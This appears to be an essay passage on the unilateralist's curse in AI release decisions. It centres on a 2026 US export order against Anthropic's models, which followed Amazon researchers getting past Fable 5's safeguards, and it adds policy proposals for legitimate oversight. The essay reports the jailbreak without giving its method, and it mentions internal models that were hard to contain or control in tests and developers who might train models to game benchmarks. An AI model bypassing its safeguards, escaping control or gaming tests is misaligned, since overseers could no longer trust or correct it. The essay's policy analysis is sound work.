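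The curse is strongest when the danger is debatable. In the paper's model, each group estimates the value of release with a random error. If the net harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each group has about a 16% chance of wrongly favouring release, and the chance that at least one of four groups releases is about 50%. If the harm is three times as large, the chance that any of ten groups releases is only about 1%.

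The calculation also assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they have all relied on the same faulty paper, they will tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, either all ten make the mistake or none does, and the risk stays at 10% however many groups there are. Groups in the same field probably fall somewhere between these cases, which would make 65% too high for them.

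The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one party can veto a release. If release would be beneficial and each of ten parties has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Rules between these extremes do much better:

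| Groups that must agree before release | Chance of a harmful release | Chance of blocking a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 65% | Almost none |
| Any two | 26% | Almost none |
| Any six | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten | Almost none | 65% |

A committee that needs every member's consent is as error-prone as a field where anyone can publish. The committee may still be the better choice for something like a pandemic virus, where a wrongful release would do far more damage than a wrongful veto.

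Bostrom and colleagues think people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They suggest three ways to do it:

- Talk to the others. Sharing data and reasoning may settle the disagreement. But the groups may not know about each other, and if they disagree about whether to spread a dangerous method, explaining it to more people may be what some of them want to avoid.
- Discount your own judgement. A group that wants to release should ask what it would think if it knew that all the others had decided against it. In the paper's example, a group that has the method to itself should release it if it expects any net benefit. With four groups, each should do so only if its estimate of the benefit is larger than a typical error.
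- Defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote, while remaining free to argue that the decision was wrong. If no vote is possible, a group can imagine one and release only if it thinks most of the others would agree.

Biologists have used the last approach. They kept to the pause that began before the Asilomar meeting until they had agreed on rules, and a group of journals later agreed to screen papers for findings that were especially easy to misuse.

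It is less obvious who should vote. A researcher who thinks a method is too dangerous to develop will never be able to release it, so a vote among the groups that could release it leaves out some of the most cautious people. It also leaves out the public, who would suffer most of the harm. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems but don't resolve them.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that their principle does badly on some historical examples. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as a serious weakness. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that deference to authority was once so strong that a bias towards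 acting alone may have usefully corrected it.

The objection is much stronger for evidence of misconduct than for working instructions. Ellsberg's colleagues worked for the government that the documents embarrassed, so whether they agreed to the release was a poor test of the public interest. A biologist who withholds a virus recipe because colleagues object can still warn the public about the danger. The curse therefore gives researchers a good reason to withhold a method when others who have it disagree about releasing it, but not to keep quiet about wrongdoing.

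### Comparing the deciders

Deferring to an institution helps only if the institution judges better than the researcher would have. The main candidates have different strengths:

| Decider | Knowledge | Independence | Accountability | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Good on the finding, poor on attackers | Gain credit by publishing | To colleagues and employers | Immediate | Their own work |
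| Journals and expert boards | Broad, but dependent on what authors send | Fairly high | Weak | Weeks to months | Papers sent to them |
| Companies | Best on their own models | Low, because they sell them | To customers, shareholders and courts | Hours to weeks | Their own models |
| Governments | Secret intelligence, uneven technical skill | Exposed to politics | To voters and courts | Hours for an order, years for a law | Mostly their own territory |
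| International bodies | Experts from many countries | Depends on member states | Indirect | Usually years | Wide, but hard to enforce |

Researchers can decide before anyone else knows there is a decision to make, but one person's view of the danger can change quickly. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction might produce a bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

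An expert board has less to gain from publication, but it may be unable to enforce its advice. The board that reviewed the bird flu papers could only make recommendations, and by then many scientists had heard the results.

Companies can see how people use their models and can change the safeguards without asking anyone. But stricter safeguards can lose them customers, and their competitors may decide differently. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded that month that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. The companies were judging different models, so both may have been right. However, no outside body was responsible for checking whether they applied similar standards.

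Governments can compel a company to act and may know things about foreign attackers that the company does not. But their reach is limited. If each country follows its own law, the most permissive one can release a finding to everyone, so the unilateralist's curse reappears among states. An international body could avoid this, but only if the states that matter join and accept its decisions.

### The June 2026 export order

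All but the last of these weaknesses became visible within a few weeks in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, and Anthropic shut off both for everyone.

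The order followed a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon warned officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and wouldn't explain the threat. The formal letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

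The order in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at such short notice, so Americans lost access to the models too.

Officials gave several reasons for acting, and only some of them concerned the bypass:

- Foreign intelligence. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern.
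- Hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that officials thought the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. They had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof", a White House official said in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*.
- Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. A senior official described the company's response as "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).
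- Chinese access. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos.

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without being threatened with export controls. Anthropic also says nobody raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak and the order. It denies refusing to fix the problem and says the government had approved Fable 5's release.

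Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic's later tests, described above, showed that several weaker models could do the same, so the bypass had apparently reached only into the safety margin.

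Anthropic was an interested party, since it was selling the model and preparing to sell its shares. But its claim is easier to check than most company claims about safety, because anyone with Amazon's report could have tried the same requests on the other models. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research, and that defenders would normally ask those questions.

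The comparison doesn't address every reason for the order. It shows that one technique added little to what attackers could already do, but an official could still worry that somebody would find a broader jailbreak, which Anthropic itself thought would probably happen eventually. It also doesn't show whether a Chinese organisation had obtained Mythos, whose hacking abilities Anthropic agreed were exceptional.

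The legal basis was unusual too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had previously advised companies that using software remotely isn't an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. The rules about military intelligence name particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. An American Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order cancelled.

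### The open letter

On 14 June a group of security professionals published an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. The signers asked the government to lift the order and made four demands of any future rules on AI:

1. The rules should rest on scientific evidence.
2. They should come from a democratic process.
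3. Enforcement should be fair and transparent.
4. The government should restrict AI only as much as public safety requires.

*Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported 54 signatures on the first day. *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (ABC News, 2026) reported more than 100 on 15 June, and *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported nearly 150 on 16 June.

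The signers argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said defenders needed the best tools available because Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They also regarded reviewing code for flaws as a basic function of any coding assistant.

Some critics agreed with the signers' conclusion but not their reasoning. According to SC Media, the security veteran Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order but accused some signers of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic limited it to Glasswing members. His point applies better to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5, which anyone could use. Many signers worked for companies that use or sell AI security tools. They were well placed to judge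 how much removing the model would harm defenders, but they had no access to whatever intelligence the government held about China.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and extended access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, at first only to a small group of approved partners, as the government had requested. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

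Besides the new classifier, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government along with the model's return:

- Early access. Designated officials will get to test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release.
- Warnings. Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
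- Resources. It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing for government testing.
- Common standards. It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security.

Anthropic doesn't describe these commitments as conditions for lifting the order, and it says some reflect work it was already doing. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to cooperate on "protocols and standards", without explaining what this involved. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreigners. Other developers therefore couldn't learn from the episode how to avoid a similar order.

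Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the bureau doesn't need their approval to notify a company by private letter that it needs a licence.

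### What the case reveals about each decider

The government acted about a day after Amazon's warning. That speed would have been a great advantage if attackers had been using a serious jailbreak. Officials also had a reasonable argument for acting before they were sure, because they could restore access later but couldn't undo an attack.

However, the order was poorly suited to the danger that triggered it. A rule based on nationality doesn't stop an American criminal from using a jailbreak, but it shuts out defenders in allied countries. The order also didn't affect the weaker models that could reportedly do the same things, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It makes more sense as a response to Chinese access to Mythos. But if that was the real reason and officials didn't raise it with Anthropic, the company had no chance to show it had already dealt with the problem.

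The decision also resembles the veto version of the unilateralist's curse. One department could withdraw Fable 5 even if several other bodies judged it safe. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute could both have given an independent view. Anthropic says that the US government and the British institute helped test the safeguards before release, and that CAISI later tested the old and new versions and found both extremely strong. Requiring CAISI to confirm the danger before the order took effect, or within a few days afterwards, would have made a mistake less likely.

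Based on its own tests, Anthropic seems to have assessed the technique correctly. But officials had a reason not to take its word, since any developer in its position would have wanted to keep selling the model. If officials' account of the company's first response is right, it also handled the dispute badly. Its later offer to share jailbreak reports and let the government retest its safeguards would have been more useful before the dispute began.

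Amazon's researchers found a weakness and reported it, as outside testers should, but there was no agreed way to rate its severity. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common severity scale. If one had existed in June, Amazon could have sent officials a score that others could check. However, companies that write a scale together may be tempted to make it lenient.

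An order from the United States removed a model from users everywhere, and no international body took part. The people affected abroad had no vote there, and their governments had no forum where they could object.

### The executive order and government access

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order meant to settle how the government would examine new models. Under it, developers can choose to give the government early access to advanced models and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who get them before the public. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says the government can have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The order also gave the administration until August to create standard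 benchmarks for the security risks of new models.

Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of this arrangement. Some officials later accused the company of failing to honour it. The accusation shows that the "voluntary" arrangement may not leave companies much choice. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's procedure. One person familiar with the June events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

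An official licensing system might be fairer than an unofficial one, because developers would know the rules and could challenge a refusal. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, warned that developers might train models to do well on benchmarks without making them safer. That is a reason to keep some test questions secret and change them often, but the government can still publish what it tests for and which scores would cause concern.

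Parts of the government also had to wait for access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American government networks and critical infrastructure. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported on 17 June that the agency had received the model about a week earlier, about two months after Anthropic gave it to the first Glasswing partners. CISA still had no clear guidance from the White House on using it. A bank could therefore search its systems with the model before the agency that advises banks on security had access. Lack of access also makes the government a weaker judge of such models, since officials must rely on what the developer and its partners tell them.

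### Models that stay inside the company

The debate in June was about whether a company should release a model, but by late 2026 a growing part of the problem was models that companies use without releasing. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", which was noticeably better than its public models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for programming, agent work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it.

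On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

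Anthropic is right that a model that escapes control can do damage from inside the company, and that a thief may steal its parameters. Withholding a model also differs from withholding a virus recipe that nobody intends to use, because the company can keep using the model. If the model is much better than any other at finding software flaws or doing AI research, the company gains an advantage over its competitors and over the governments that are supposed to supervise it. Outside researchers can't study the model's failures, and defenders get no help from it unless the company offers it. The company may have good reasons for secrecy, but secrecy also gives it more power and leaves fewer people able to object.

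Rules that apply at release may miss models that companies use only internally. The June executive order counts the government's 30 days back from when other partners get a model, so a company that never shares a model may never have to offer it for testing. To cover them, supervision would have to begin when a company starts to rely on a model internally, or when the model passes a capability threshold.

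The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a step towards outside checks. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" gives each company considerable freedom to decide when outsiders may test its models. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so the agreement does little about the least cautious developer, who matters most under the unilateralist's curse.

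### What legitimacy would require

Every possible decision-maker has a serious weakness, so it probably makes sense to divide the work. A developer can act first because it knows the model and can change it fastest. Independent testers can check the developer's claims, a government can overrule the developer when the danger to the public is great enough, and a court or panel can review the government's actions. People who disagree about the risk could still accept the result if the procedure met five requirements.

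An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Companies shouldn't have to learn even a rough criterion like this from a news report. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control that specifies which technical features of a model it is concerned about. The rule would then apply to OpenAI and Google as well as to Anthropic.

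The government could let others dispute the importance of a jailbreak without publishing it. It could show the evidence to the developer and a few independent experts with security clearance, who could test whether other models behave the same way. Intelligence about China would be harder to share, but cleared experts could still check whether the proposed restriction would address the concern.

The customer with Canadian staff could sue, but few lawsuits finish within the 18 days the order lasted. A standing appeals panel that could hear a case within a week would be more useful, especially for smaller companies that can't negotiate with cabinet members every day.

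**Time limits.** Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An emergency order could instead expire after, say, 14 days unless the government gave reasons to renew it. Officials could still act within hours when they had to, but they would have to return with better evidence afterwards. A restriction on a biological method might need to last much longer, but somebody should still have to justify each renewal.

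The order hurt foreign employees, defenders in allied countries and ordinary users, while large American organisations on the approved list got Mythos 5 back first. The review panel could include representatives of small defenders and foreign users, or at least be required to hear from them before it renews a restriction. Foreign governments might reasonably expect the same for their own citizens.

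These requirements would slow some decisions, which will frustrate companies and officials who are certain of the danger. The 14-day limit is meant for cases where they can't wait. The requirements should also apply to developers that restrict access themselves. Anthropic can end a user's access under its Cyber Verification Program at its sole discretion. A small security firm that loses its tools this way needs an independent appeal at least as much as Anthropic did in June.
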